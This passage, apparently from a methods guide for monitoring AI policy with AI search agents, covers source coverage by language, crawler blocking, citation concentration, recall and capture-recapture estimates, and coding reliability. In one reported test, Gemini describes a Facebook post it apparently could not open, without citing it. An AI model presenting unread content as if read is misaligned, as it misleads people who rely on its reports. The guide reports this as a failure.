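A search in a country's language can still return mostly foreign sources. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview questions about mental health in June and July 2026. For questions in Spanish, 11.3% of citations went to websites with the national domain of a Spanish-speaking country, such as .es or .mx. The share rose to 46.2% when the researchers also counted Spanish-language pages on other websites, many of which belonged to the US government. Answers in Ukrainian relied heavily on pages that foreign governments had written for refugees. Answers in Japanese used more domestic sources, probably because Japanese institutions publish a lot online.

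The 11.3% figure probably undercounts local sources, since many newspapers in Spain and Latin America use .com addresses. The researchers also worked from the United States, which may have skewed the results toward American pages, and they asked only three questions in each language other than English. But the basic problem also applies to policy. A question in Spanish about AI regulation in Mexico could bring up Spanish-language pages from Washington or Madrid, and a check of the language alone would count them as local coverage.

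Google's product cited no sources in 30% of its Hindi answers, and ChatGPT cited none in 23% of its Japanese answers and 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana.

### Following AI policy in China, the EU and India

The recommendations here are inferences from these studies, and nobody has tested them on policy monitoring. The idea of a minimum language cover is a good place to start. The analyst lists the people and institutions whose positions matter, notes the languages in which each one publishes, and picks a set of languages that reaches all of them. This table gives a first version for each place, to adapt to the topic:

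| Place | Languages | Examples of local search terms | Local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese, English | 人工智能 征求意见稿 ("artificial intelligence, draft for comment") | Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry, National People's Congress, national standards bodies, Chinese-language press |
| EU | English and the languages of the most relevant member states | "KI-Verordnung" and "règlement sur l'IA" (German and French names for the AI Act) | EU institutions, national parliaments, ministries and regulators, national press |
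| India | English, Hindi and the languages of relevant states | कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता and एआई (two Hindi terms for AI) | Electronics and IT ministry, parliament, Press Information Bureau, state governments, Hindi and regional press |

The log should record the exact wording of every search, its language, the date and the search engine, including searches that returned nothing useful. For each page the agent opens, it should add the language, the publisher, the publisher's country and whether the text is an original or a translation. It should also give the number of searches and opened pages in each language, because an agent can make one search in Hindi and do the rest in English. The product's search history is a safer source for this information than a list the agent writes afterwards, which may contain mistakes.

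The agent's instructions can specify the languages, so that it doesn't have to guess them, and can require local spellings of names. *MARS* (2026) similarly instructs its search agent to translate or transliterate names into the form most likely to appear in the target language.

For China, the log should record the search engine as well as the language. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, ran 500 general questions through both engines and compared the websites cited in their AI summaries. Google's Chinese and English summaries shared only 179 of 5,341 websites. When both engines searched in Chinese, Baidu and Google shared 103 of 3,183. The researchers ran each question once per setting, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between searches. Even so, a monitor that uses only Google could miss many of the sites Baidu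 shows. Some local sources will be state-controlled media, and the log should label them as such.

Ready-made collections of AI policies may not fill the gap. The dataset in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) has English source texts for 1,162 of its 1,233 laws and other policy documents. Of the 23 with Chinese source texts, 10 have no English version. For an important Chinese rule, the analyst should save the original and have someone who reads Chinese check the clauses the brief relies on.

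The EU publishes its final legal texts in English and its other official languages, but national ministers, regulators and unions usually argue about them in their own languages. A brief that covers the European Commission, the German regulator and a French union probably needs searches in English, German and French. German pages may come from Austria or Switzerland, and French ones from Canada, so the publisher's country matters here too. For disputed points, the analyst can ask the agent the same question in English and in the local language, then open the original documents if the answers differ.

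India's central government publishes much of its policy in English, so an English-only brief can look complete while missing the debate in the Hindi press and in the states. Hindi searches need both terms in the table, because newspapers use both the full Hindi phrase and the English abbreviation in Hindi script. A brief on a bill in Tamil Nadu needs searches in Tamil, and one on West Bengal needs searches in Bengali. The results need checking, because Tamil pages may come from Sri Lanka and Bengali pages from Bangladesh. If the log shows that no pages were opened in one of these languages, the brief should state that it doesn't cover that part of the debate.

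## Measurements of the outlets and platforms that agents reach

An agent that searches in the right languages can still miss much of a debate. Suppose a regional newspaper reports that a trade union opposes the AI bill. The article may not make it into the Monday brief, for several reasons. The search engine may never have indexed it, or may rank it too low for the agent to see. The newspaper may block AI companies' programs or keep the article behind a paywall or login. The agent may also read the article but cite something else.

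The last two stages leave traces in chat logs. Amani and colleagues collected logs from 613 people who donated their conversations with four chatbots. They counted how many pages the search engines returned and what share of them the answers cited:

| Chatbot | Results per search | Results per user question | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.1 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Grok | 9.0 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
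| Claude | 9.2 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

A question to ChatGPT about the bill therefore returns about 43 results, however many articles came out that week. Deep research agents run more searches, but each search may still return only a short list. Citation rates also depend on the product. Grok's was 1.8% in the donated logs and 25.5% when the researchers sent 1,000 user questions to Grok-4.3 through its API.

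### What robots.txt controls

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically. Websites tell them which pages they may visit in a plain text file called robots.txt. A newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers but doesn't want OpenAI to train models on its articles could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

Each rule names a crawler, and the slash stands for the whole site. The file is a request from the site's owner, so it works only if the crawler reads and obeys it.

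The newspaper can make this distinction because AI companies use different crawlers for different jobs:

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collect text for training models | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Collect pages for search results | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Open a page in response to a user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

A site that blocks only GPTBot remains open to ChatGPT's live search. Blocking OAI-SearchBot affects monitoring more, because OpenAI then leaves the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, except for navigation links. OpenAI warns that robots.txt "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the visit. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its earlier commitment to follow robots.txt in these cases, according to PPC Land. Anthropic promises that all three of its crawlers obey robots.txt and do not try to bypass CAPTCHAs. Agents from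 different companies may therefore differ in which pages they open.

Google separates the use of web pages for training from their use to support Gemini's answers less clearly. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) point out in *LLMs as Gatekeepers* that the Google-Extended setting covers both.

Some publishers also make exceptions for companies that pay them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that publishers including the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors' crawlers. An analyst following the French debate might therefore get Le Monde's articles through ChatGPT but not through another company's agent.

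### Which news sites block AI crawlers

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% disallowed GPTBot. The share was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% among those rated mixed and 3.7% among those rated low. By political leaning, it was 58.0% among neutral outlets, 19.6% among left-leaning outlets and 4.1% among right-leaning outlets.

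The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses outlets by hand. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used the same ratings and found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one of 63 AI crawlers, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Both studies rely on one organisation's judgement, so their agreement does not confirm that the ratings are right. Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on English-language outlets, so the results may not apply to the Polish or Hindi press.

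Sites can also refuse a crawler's request outright, often using protection services such as Cloudflare. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. When they used the name of another Anthropic crawler, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Reputable and misinformation sites therefore differ much less in actual refusals than in their robots.txt files. The test changed only the crawler's name, so sites that also check where a request comes from may treat the real crawlers differently.

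The figures for GPTBot exaggerate what a live search loses. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a standards body for the news industry, gives separate figures for each crawler. These are some of its 2026 results for 504 publishers:

| Crawler | Main use | Publishers blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 38.1% |
| ChatGPT-User | Opening pages for users | 24.8% |
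| OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT search | 20.0% |
| Claude-User | Opening pages for users | 18.3% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft's search engine | 1.2% |

About half as many publishers block OpenAI's search crawler as block its training crawler. Hardly any block Bingbot, probably because they would lose visitors from Bing search.

Blocking is more common among the largest outlets. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler, and that 71% blocked at least one crawler that serves live searches. The second figure probably overstates how much live search is blocked, because 66% of sites blocked Claude-Web, which is not among the three crawlers Anthropic now lists, according to Search Engine Journal's breakdown of the same study. Some publishers seem to block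 this outdated crawler but not its successors. Fewer sites blocked OAI-SearchBot (49%), ChatGPT-User (40%) and Perplexity-User (17%).

Blocking also varies by country. *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* (Fletcher, 2024) found that at the end of 2023, 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. The rates have probably changed since, but gaps of this size would distort a comparison of press debates. An agent that can read most Polish newspapers but few American ones may see more Polish coverage of AI regulation and therefore report that the topic gets more attention in Poland.

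### What agents use instead

Blocking an AI crawler reduces an outlet's visibility but does not eliminate it. Zhou and colleagues tracked visits to 8,082 news and media sites from 2022 to 2025 and found that blocking Perplexity's crawler cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46–48%. They compared the change in visits at sites that blocked the crawler with the change at sites that did not. The two groups had followed similar trends before the block, which makes it more likely that the block caused the fall.

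Even if good outlets block more often, AI products have so far sent a larger share of their visits to sites with high factual ratings than ordinary search engines have. In 2025, highly rated sites received 61.5–70.9% of the visits that AI products sent to this group of sites, compared with 55.3% of the visits from search engines. Newspapers received a smaller share of visits from AI products (6–13%) than from search engines (23.6%). Academic journals, foundations and other organisations accounted for much of the difference.

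This result is mixed for a brief on an AI bill, because a think tank's report may explain the bill accurately, but the regional newspaper is more likely to have the union leader's speech. Zhou and colleagues counted readers' clicks, which are only indirect evidence of what the products cited. The journalists' 2025 test may also have made access to news look easier than it is, because broadcasters lifted their blocks for it.

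### A narrow set of outlets

Among the news outlets that AI products do cite, a few receive a large share of the citations. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers. If outlet *i* has *sᵢ* per cent of the market, the index is the sum of the squared shares:

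HHI = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + … + *sₙ*²

Four outlets with 25% each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one outlet has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would be just as concentrated, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second.

Carragher and Carley calculated the index for each of 76 countries from visits to news outlets and from citations of the same outlets. In the median country, citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as visits for Grok, 1.35 times for ChatGPT and 2.08 times for Gemini. When they grouped outlets by owner, the ratios ranged from 1.11 to 1.79. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 countries, so popularity explains only part of the pattern.

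Some of this concentration may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few links, while a country's readers spread their visits over hundreds of sites. The citation counts also come from a commercial collection of mostly English questions that emphasizes the United States. They don't show how an agent would behave when asked in Polish about a Polish bill. But the direction was the same for all five products in the main test, so an analyst who needs local and specialist outlets should name them in the prompt.

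### State media in local-language answers

Searching in a country's own language can bring in more of its state-controlled media. Carragher and Carley studied this with a public collection of user questions, about 40% of them not in English. State-controlled media made up 16.7% of citations to a country's outlets when users asked in that country's language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

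The researchers also compared state-controlled outlets with commercial ones of similar popularity and found that the products cited the state outlets 1.65 times as often. The state outlets' share of citations was 1.01 times their share of visits, while the commercial outlets' share of citations was only 0.61 times theirs. The products may therefore be missing commercial outlets more than they favour state ones. Crawler blocking could be one reason, but the researchers did not test this.

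The evidence is also narrow. It covers 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Russia and China account for most of the effect. Questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin led to 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. When each country was given equal weight, there was no statistically significant preference. Carragher and Carley regard their findings on AI products as hypotheses for further study, so an analyst shouldn't assume the same bias everywhere.

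### Reddit in one agent, none in another

The social platforms that appear in search results vary even more from product to product. In the logs that Amani and colleagues collected, Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results and ranked high in DeepSeek's, but neither appeared in Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the other products' results.

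Users of different chatbots may ask about different things, which could explain some of the variation in donated logs. That difference is unlikely to explain why a site as large as Reddit was missing from Claude's results. The gap could delay early warning of AI incidents, because if users first describe a malfunctioning AI system on Reddit, an agent without Reddit results can't find the story until someone repeats it elsewhere.

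In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 could read pages on Facebook and the Chinese platform WeChat. On 31 October 2026, they gave each model the addresses of a Facebook post by Brisbane City Council about waste collection and a WeChat article about a cooperation agreement, and asked a question about the content. In five of the six attempts, the model reported that it could not open the page. In the sixth, Gemini described a suspended waste collection without citing a source or showing that it had read the post.

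An analyst could easily mistake such an account for the contents of the post. Claude handled this better by offering related material and saying that it had not confirmed the connection.

The test covered only two pages, so it can't show how often agents fail on Facebook or WeChat. Its result does match the experience of a journalist in China whom the researchers interviewed. Many Chinese companies and new media outlets publish only through WeChat accounts, and the journalist has to look for that material by hand because AI tools can't find it.

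The same researchers also tested a freely accessible page, a German investigation by the newsroom CORRECTIV into a factory's use of groundwater. When asked an open question about the factory's permit, two models found no figures and Gemini gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once they had the article's address. An agent that misses a source may therefore still be able to read it, and giving the agent a list of addresses can help where a better question would not.

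Yu, Chi and colleagues did not test video. A YouTube link in the search results doesn't prove that an agent used what people said in the recording, since the agent may have seen only the title and description. An analyst can check by asking the agent about a remark made midway through a committee hearing and not reported on any written page.

A similar test works for X, Reddit, TikTok, Telegram and WeChat. The analyst picks ten public posts on each platform and asks the agent about a detail in each one, first without the post's URL and then with it. The analyst records the answers, and needs to repeat the test every few months because platforms can change their rules on automated access. A monitor that only collects posts from X has a clearly defined sampling frame, but it cannot show what people report elsewhere.

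### AI-generated pages among the sources

Some of the pages that agents reach are AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four products 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 cited pages, extracted the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, an AI-writing detector. Pangram classified about 16% of these texts as AI-generated or probably AI-generated.

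Such pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These shares are not directly comparable with the overall 16%, because they appear to include pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

The researchers call 16% a lower bound because Pangram tends to miss AI-generated text. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by human writers, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%. However, the researchers could not read 27% of the cited pages. Many were PDFs or images, and others were inaccessible or gone. If none of those were AI-generated, the share among all cited pages would be about 12%.

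AI-generated text can be accurate, as when a ministry drafts a factual press release with a chatbot, and a detector can't distinguish such text from an invented news story. The greater risk in policy monitoring is false corroboration. Three websites that automatically rewrite the same article may look like three independent sources for the claim that a ministry opposes a bill.

In the study, 97% of the AI-generated pages were on websites outside the 25 most cited. Most of the websites appeared only once, so an analyst will often not have heard of them. It makes sense to check a brief's unfamiliar sites first, looking for a named publisher and an original document behind each claim.

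### Testing a search by hand

To learn what an agent misses, an analyst has to compare its results with a sample compiled by hand. Content analysts test keyword searches of newspaper databases in the same way, and calculate two numbers:

- Search recall = relevant items found ÷ all relevant items in the sample
- Precision = relevant items found ÷ all items found

To test an agent, an analyst could choose five outlets and ten random days, read everything those outlets published on those days, and mark each item about the AI bill. Suppose the analyst marks 50 items, and the agent, given the same outlets and days, returns 60, including 40 of those 50. The agent's recall is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%, and its precision is 40 ÷ 60 = 67%. With a sample this small, its true recall could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%.

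The ten missing items may be more useful than the percentage. The bill may appear in some of them as "the algorithm law", and the analyst can add that phrase to the instructions. Others may all come from one regional newspaper that blocks the agent. Better instructions will not recover those, so the analyst has to read that newspaper separately.

A single recall figure can also hide gaps. An agent might find 95% of the items in national newspapers but only 30% of those in regional ones, so evaluators should calculate recall separately for each type of outlet and each language. Unlike a fixed keyword search, an agent also chooses different queries each time, so running the test several times shows how much of the result is due to chance.

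The sample has to include the kinds of sources that the agent is likely to miss. If the analyst chooses five outlets because they often appear in the agent's briefs, the test will make the agent look better than it is. The test also provides no information about outlets and platforms that the analyst left off the list.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Reading everything is often impossible, but comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 60% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

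Suppose one search finds 120 relevant statements about the bill and another finds 100, with 60 in common. If *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two results and *m* is the overlap, the estimated total is:

*N* = (*n₁* × *n₂*) ÷ *m* = (120 × 100) ÷ 60 = 200

The first search therefore has an estimated recall of 120 ÷ 200 = 60%, and the second 100 ÷ 200 = 50%. Together they found 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 different statements, which leaves about 40 that neither found. With chance variation alone, the true total could be between about 177 and 221.

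The estimate assumes that both searches cover the same period and topic, and that the analyst matches the results correctly, which requires a rule on whether one agency story in 20 newspapers counts as one item or 20. It also assumes that each statement has a similar chance of being found, and that finding it in one search doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other.

The last two assumptions usually fail. Almost any search will find the prime minister's speech, but both searches may miss a local councillor's statement. Prominent items inflate the overlap between the searches, which lowers the estimated total and makes coverage look better than it is.

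### When two agents share an index

The problem is worse when both searches use the same index. Suppose 300 relevant statements exist, but the search engine both agents use has indexed only 150. The first agent finds 120 of the 150 and the second finds 100. If they search independently within the index, they will have about 80 in common. The estimated total is then (120 × 100) ÷ 80 = 150, so the first agent appears to have a recall of 120 ÷ 150 = 80%, but its true recall is 120 ÷ 300 = 40%.

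The method correctly estimated the number of statements in the index, but it can't detect the 150 outside it because neither agent could have found them. Comparing Gemini with Google's own AI search summaries would carry the same risk, since both retrieve pages through Google's search index.

Agents from different companies can also miss the same sources. In the IPTC tracker, 86% of the publishers that block OpenAI's GPTBot also block Anthropic's ClaudeBot. These crawlers collect training data, but if publishers treat search crawlers the same way, many of the same newspapers will be missing from both companies' search results.

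Carragher and Carley found direct evidence that products favour the same outlets. They ranked each country's outlets by how often each product cited them, and compared the rankings. A typical product's ranking correlated at 0.51 with the outlets' popularity. If popularity were the only thing two products had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, but they correlated at 0.65. The products might share an index, similar ranking methods or a preference for the same well-known names. Whatever the reason, a second agent adds less new information than one would expect from a separate product.

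Two searches can also overlap too little. If one agent finds 120 statements in English and another finds 100 in Hindi, they might have only 10 in common. The formula would then give a total of 1,200, even if the true number were 300. A separate estimate for each language is safer.

A second search is more useful if it reaches sources by a different route from the agent's. To check an agent's coverage of the AI bill, an analyst could use the parliament's own records, a subscription newspaper archive or a colleague's manual search. Both searches will still find prominent statements, so the estimated total is best read as a minimum. In the first example, the analyst could write that there were probably at least 200 statements and that the agent found no more than about 60% of them.

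## Agreement between AI and human coders

Once an agent has collected the week's statements about the AI bill, the analyst may want to know how many support the bill and how many oppose it. The agent can find every statement and still classify them badly. Content analysts have a standard procedure for testing how reliable such labels are, and it works for models as well as for people.

### How content analysts code texts

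1. Define the concept. The analyst decides what "opposing the bill" means, for example asking parliament to reject it as a whole.
2. Write the codebook. This turns the definition into rules and examples, including for difficult cases such as groups that want a tougher bill.
3. Train the coders. They practise on texts that won't count in the test and discuss the ones they find hard.
4. Have at least two coders label the same random sample of texts without consulting each other.
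5. Measure their agreement, corrected for chance.
6. Look at the disagreements and revise the codebook.
7. Test the revised codebook on fresh texts. The coders have already discussed the old ones, and the new rules were written to fit them.

The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* describes coding, measuring and revising as a cycle that coders repeat until they agree well enough.

Coders must be independent. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of reliability: stability (a coder gives the same labels later), reproducibility (different coders with the same instructions give the same labels) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Running the same model twice tests only its stability.

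*Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (Lacy, Watson and colleagues, 2015) emphasises that the test is also meant to assess the codebook more than the coders. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for statements in which European leaders claim credit for the results of EU summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Other researchers who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model is in the same position as these other researchers, since it gets the written rules but not the conversations behind them.

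### When 95% agreement is poor

Suppose two coders read 1,000 articles and flag the ones about the AI bill. Each flags 50, and they have 25 in common:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A doesn't flag | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 25 + 925 = 950 articles, or 95%, but almost all of those articles have nothing to do with the bill. Of the 75 articles that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only a third.

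Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the coders would agree by chance. If each flagged 5% of the articles at random, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, and neither would flag 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. The expected agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders' agreement was slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect.

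The correction matters most for rare topics. A third coder who read none of the articles and flagged nothing would also agree with coder A on 95% of them, but kappa would be 0. If the topic were common and each coder flagged 500 articles, 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. Reports of AI incidents are rare in the general news, so a high percentage of agreement on them means little.

Rare topics also make kappa less precise. Even with 1,000 articles, the kappa in the example could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.62, because so few articles concern the bill. Nakamura and colleagues saw the effect of rare labels in real data. In four of their 14 coding tasks, fewer than 14% of texts belonged to the category. The coders agreed on more than 85% of texts in each of these tasks, but their agreement corrected for chance was below 0.45.

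### Kappa or alpha, and how high

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction starting from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

In the example, the coders disagree on 5% of articles. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from their pooled 2,000 would differ. Since 5% of those labels are flags, this is about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.095, again about 0.47.

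Kappa and alpha differ when one coder uses a category much more often than the other. Suppose two coders agree on 60 of 100 articles. If each flags 50, kappa and alpha are both about 0.20. If one flags 30 and the other flags the same 30 plus 40 more, alpha stays at 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31, even though the coders now disagree systematically about what belongs in the category. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa partly for this reason. Their objection is relevant when testing a model that flags far more articles than people do.

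Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered categories. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles presented a political challenger's chances, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted the same. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they weighted disagreements.

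Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Lacy and colleagues write that there is no definitive answer on the minimum, and that researchers still need to study how reliability relates to valid conclusions. But they don't think a category's difficulty justifies a lower standard, and they report exceeding 0.80 themselves when coding whether texts were positive or negative. They also write that researchers still disagree about which measure to use, though alpha and kappa often give similar values.

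### What F1 adds

Researchers who test models often report F1 instead. This score needs a gold standard, usually labels from human coders. For one category, it combines precision and recall, with the model's flags in place of search results:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If coder A's labels were the gold standard in the example, coder B's precision and recall would both be 25 ÷ 50, for an F1 of 0.50. The 925 articles that neither coder flagged don't affect the score. A coder also can't get a good score by flagging everything, because recall would be 100% but precision only 5%, for an F1 of about 0.10.

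When there are several categories, "macro-F1" is the plain average of their F1 scores, while "weighted F1" counts large categories more and can hide a failure in a small one. Both count every disagreement with the gold standard as the model's mistake, even when the gold standard is wrong.

### Almost perfect on clear posts

Very cheap models now do well on clear texts. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) presents ContentBench, a public test published in February 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers, and the tested models had to sort them into sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure.

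Of the 59 models that Haman tested in September 2025, the ten best gave the expected label to 97–99.8% of posts. Coding 50,000 posts with one of them would have cost between one and about five dollars at the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model that many older studies relied on, gave the expected label to 79.6% of posts in the half of the test that had equal numbers of each category.

The weaker models had trouble with sarcasm. One post claimed to be "deeply impressed" by a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point exam, and only 11 of the 59 models recognised the mockery, while the others labelled it genuine praise. On average, the models recognised 52% of the sarcastic posts in the balanced half, compared with 93–96% for each of the other categories. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4% of the sarcastic posts in the harder half. If an MP congratulated the minister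 on "a bill so flexible that nobody will ever have to obey it", a model like that would probably count the MP as a supporter.

The 97–99.8% measures agreement with labels set by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, not by human coders. A post entered the test only if all three models agreed on its label, and Haman alone then checked every label. For the balanced half, the models agreed on 500 of 518 candidate posts, so almost all of these posts were clear from the start. The four highest scores also went to Google models, and a Google model had helped to write and label the posts, which may have favoured Google's models. The test shows that a cheap model can reproduce an expensive model's labels on short, clear posts, but parliamentary speeches are longer and often less clear.

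### Disagreement over the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues compared models with people directly. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one yes-or-no question from each, such as whether a text is about taxes, and drew 100 texts. The three researchers, all PhD students, coded the texts separately, and so did 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. These are the average alphas, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse:

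| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between a model and people | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

Models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The models also had trouble with the texts that people found hard. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, when two people gave a text the same label, the models matched the third person about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the models matched the third person 66% of the time. A group of 165 paid online workers agreed with the researchers less than the newer models did.

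Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the model should not automatically be considered wrong, and that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. Their results support this for coders who, like theirs, were untrained and never discussed cases. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more.

Agreement among the human coders was also low. In 11 of the 14 tasks, their alpha was below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. For emotive rhetoric it was −0.02, which is no better than chance, so a model that matches people on such a task is matching coders who don't agree on what they are measuring.

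A better codebook helped people and some models. In one task, coders judged whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions, so a codebook that helps people may be too complicated for a small model.

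### Where models do better than people

Haman's review of earlier research includes two studies in which models outperformed human coders. Gilardi and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT labelled topics, stances and frames better than paid online workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Törnberg (2025) found that GPT-4 was more accurate and more reliable than both experts and online workers on political Twitter messages. Many research projects have used online workers to label texts, so a model can improve on the labelling an analyst could otherwise afford.

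A model can also recode a whole archive when the codebook changes, which few human teams have time to do. Its prompt is a complete record of its instructions, whereas human coders may follow conventions that nobody wrote down.

Other studies in the same review report less favourable results. Gielens and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on debates about social policy, which resemble the debate over an AI bill. Its overall accuracy was high, but its precision and recall varied greatly between types of argument. Goodall and colleagues (2026) found that models were far from reliable at coding ethnographic texts, even for features on which people agreed strongly. An analyst therefore can't assume a model that codes topics well will also recognise arguments well.

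### Mistakes that belong to the codebook

When a model and the gold standard disagree, someone has to work out which is wrong. Tai and Li published a procedure for this in November 2026. It begins by finding the categories with the worst scores and the ones that the model most often confuses. A researcher then reads five to ten texts for each pattern of errors and chooses among four explanations:

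- The rule is clear and the model didn't follow it.
- The human label is wrong, or similar texts have different human labels.
- The codebook is incomplete or contradicts itself, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The codebook leaves a question open that only the researchers can settle, because any answer would change what they are measuring.

Tai and Li used a codebook that sorts short news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. A small model that other researchers had trained for the task had a weighted F1 of 0.78 but found only 16% of the events in the category "Other". Llama-3.3-70B, which had no special training, had a lower weighted F1, 0.71, but found 42% of them.

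The codebook was part of the problem. It defined an assassination as a deliberate attack on a particular person, but a later note extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds. The entry for "Other" mostly described what the category excluded. Tai and Li rewrote both entries and tested them on 1,045 new reports. Llama's F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "Other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, although the rule for riots had not changed. The average over all 12 categories barely moved, so a researcher who checked only the average would have missed these improvements.

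In other cases the human labels were at fault. Tai and Li list six very similar reports of security forces attacking or destroying the property of suspected militants and outlaws. Human coders labeled three as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants. Llama labeled all six as attacks on combatants. Three of its answers therefore count as errors in the F1 score, although Llama was more consistent than the human coders.

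The codebook on credit-claiming had a contradiction that could easily occur in policy work. One rule classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed leaders to claim credit for future actions. Human coders gave a different label to 29 of the 70 statements that Llama labelled descriptive. After Tai and Li clarified that the label depended on whether the speaker credited anyone, the F1 for statements sharing credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on new texts.

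Some codebook fixes worked for only one model. Tai and Li wrote another clarification based on Gemma-4-31B's errors. It raised Gemma's F1 for the category in question by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average over all categories by 0.035. Changing the model is therefore a reason to repeat the test, even if the codebook stays the same.

These gains show that the models came closer to the existing labels, but not that the new rules are better. Tai and Li did not have people code with the revised versions.

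### Right labels without the rules

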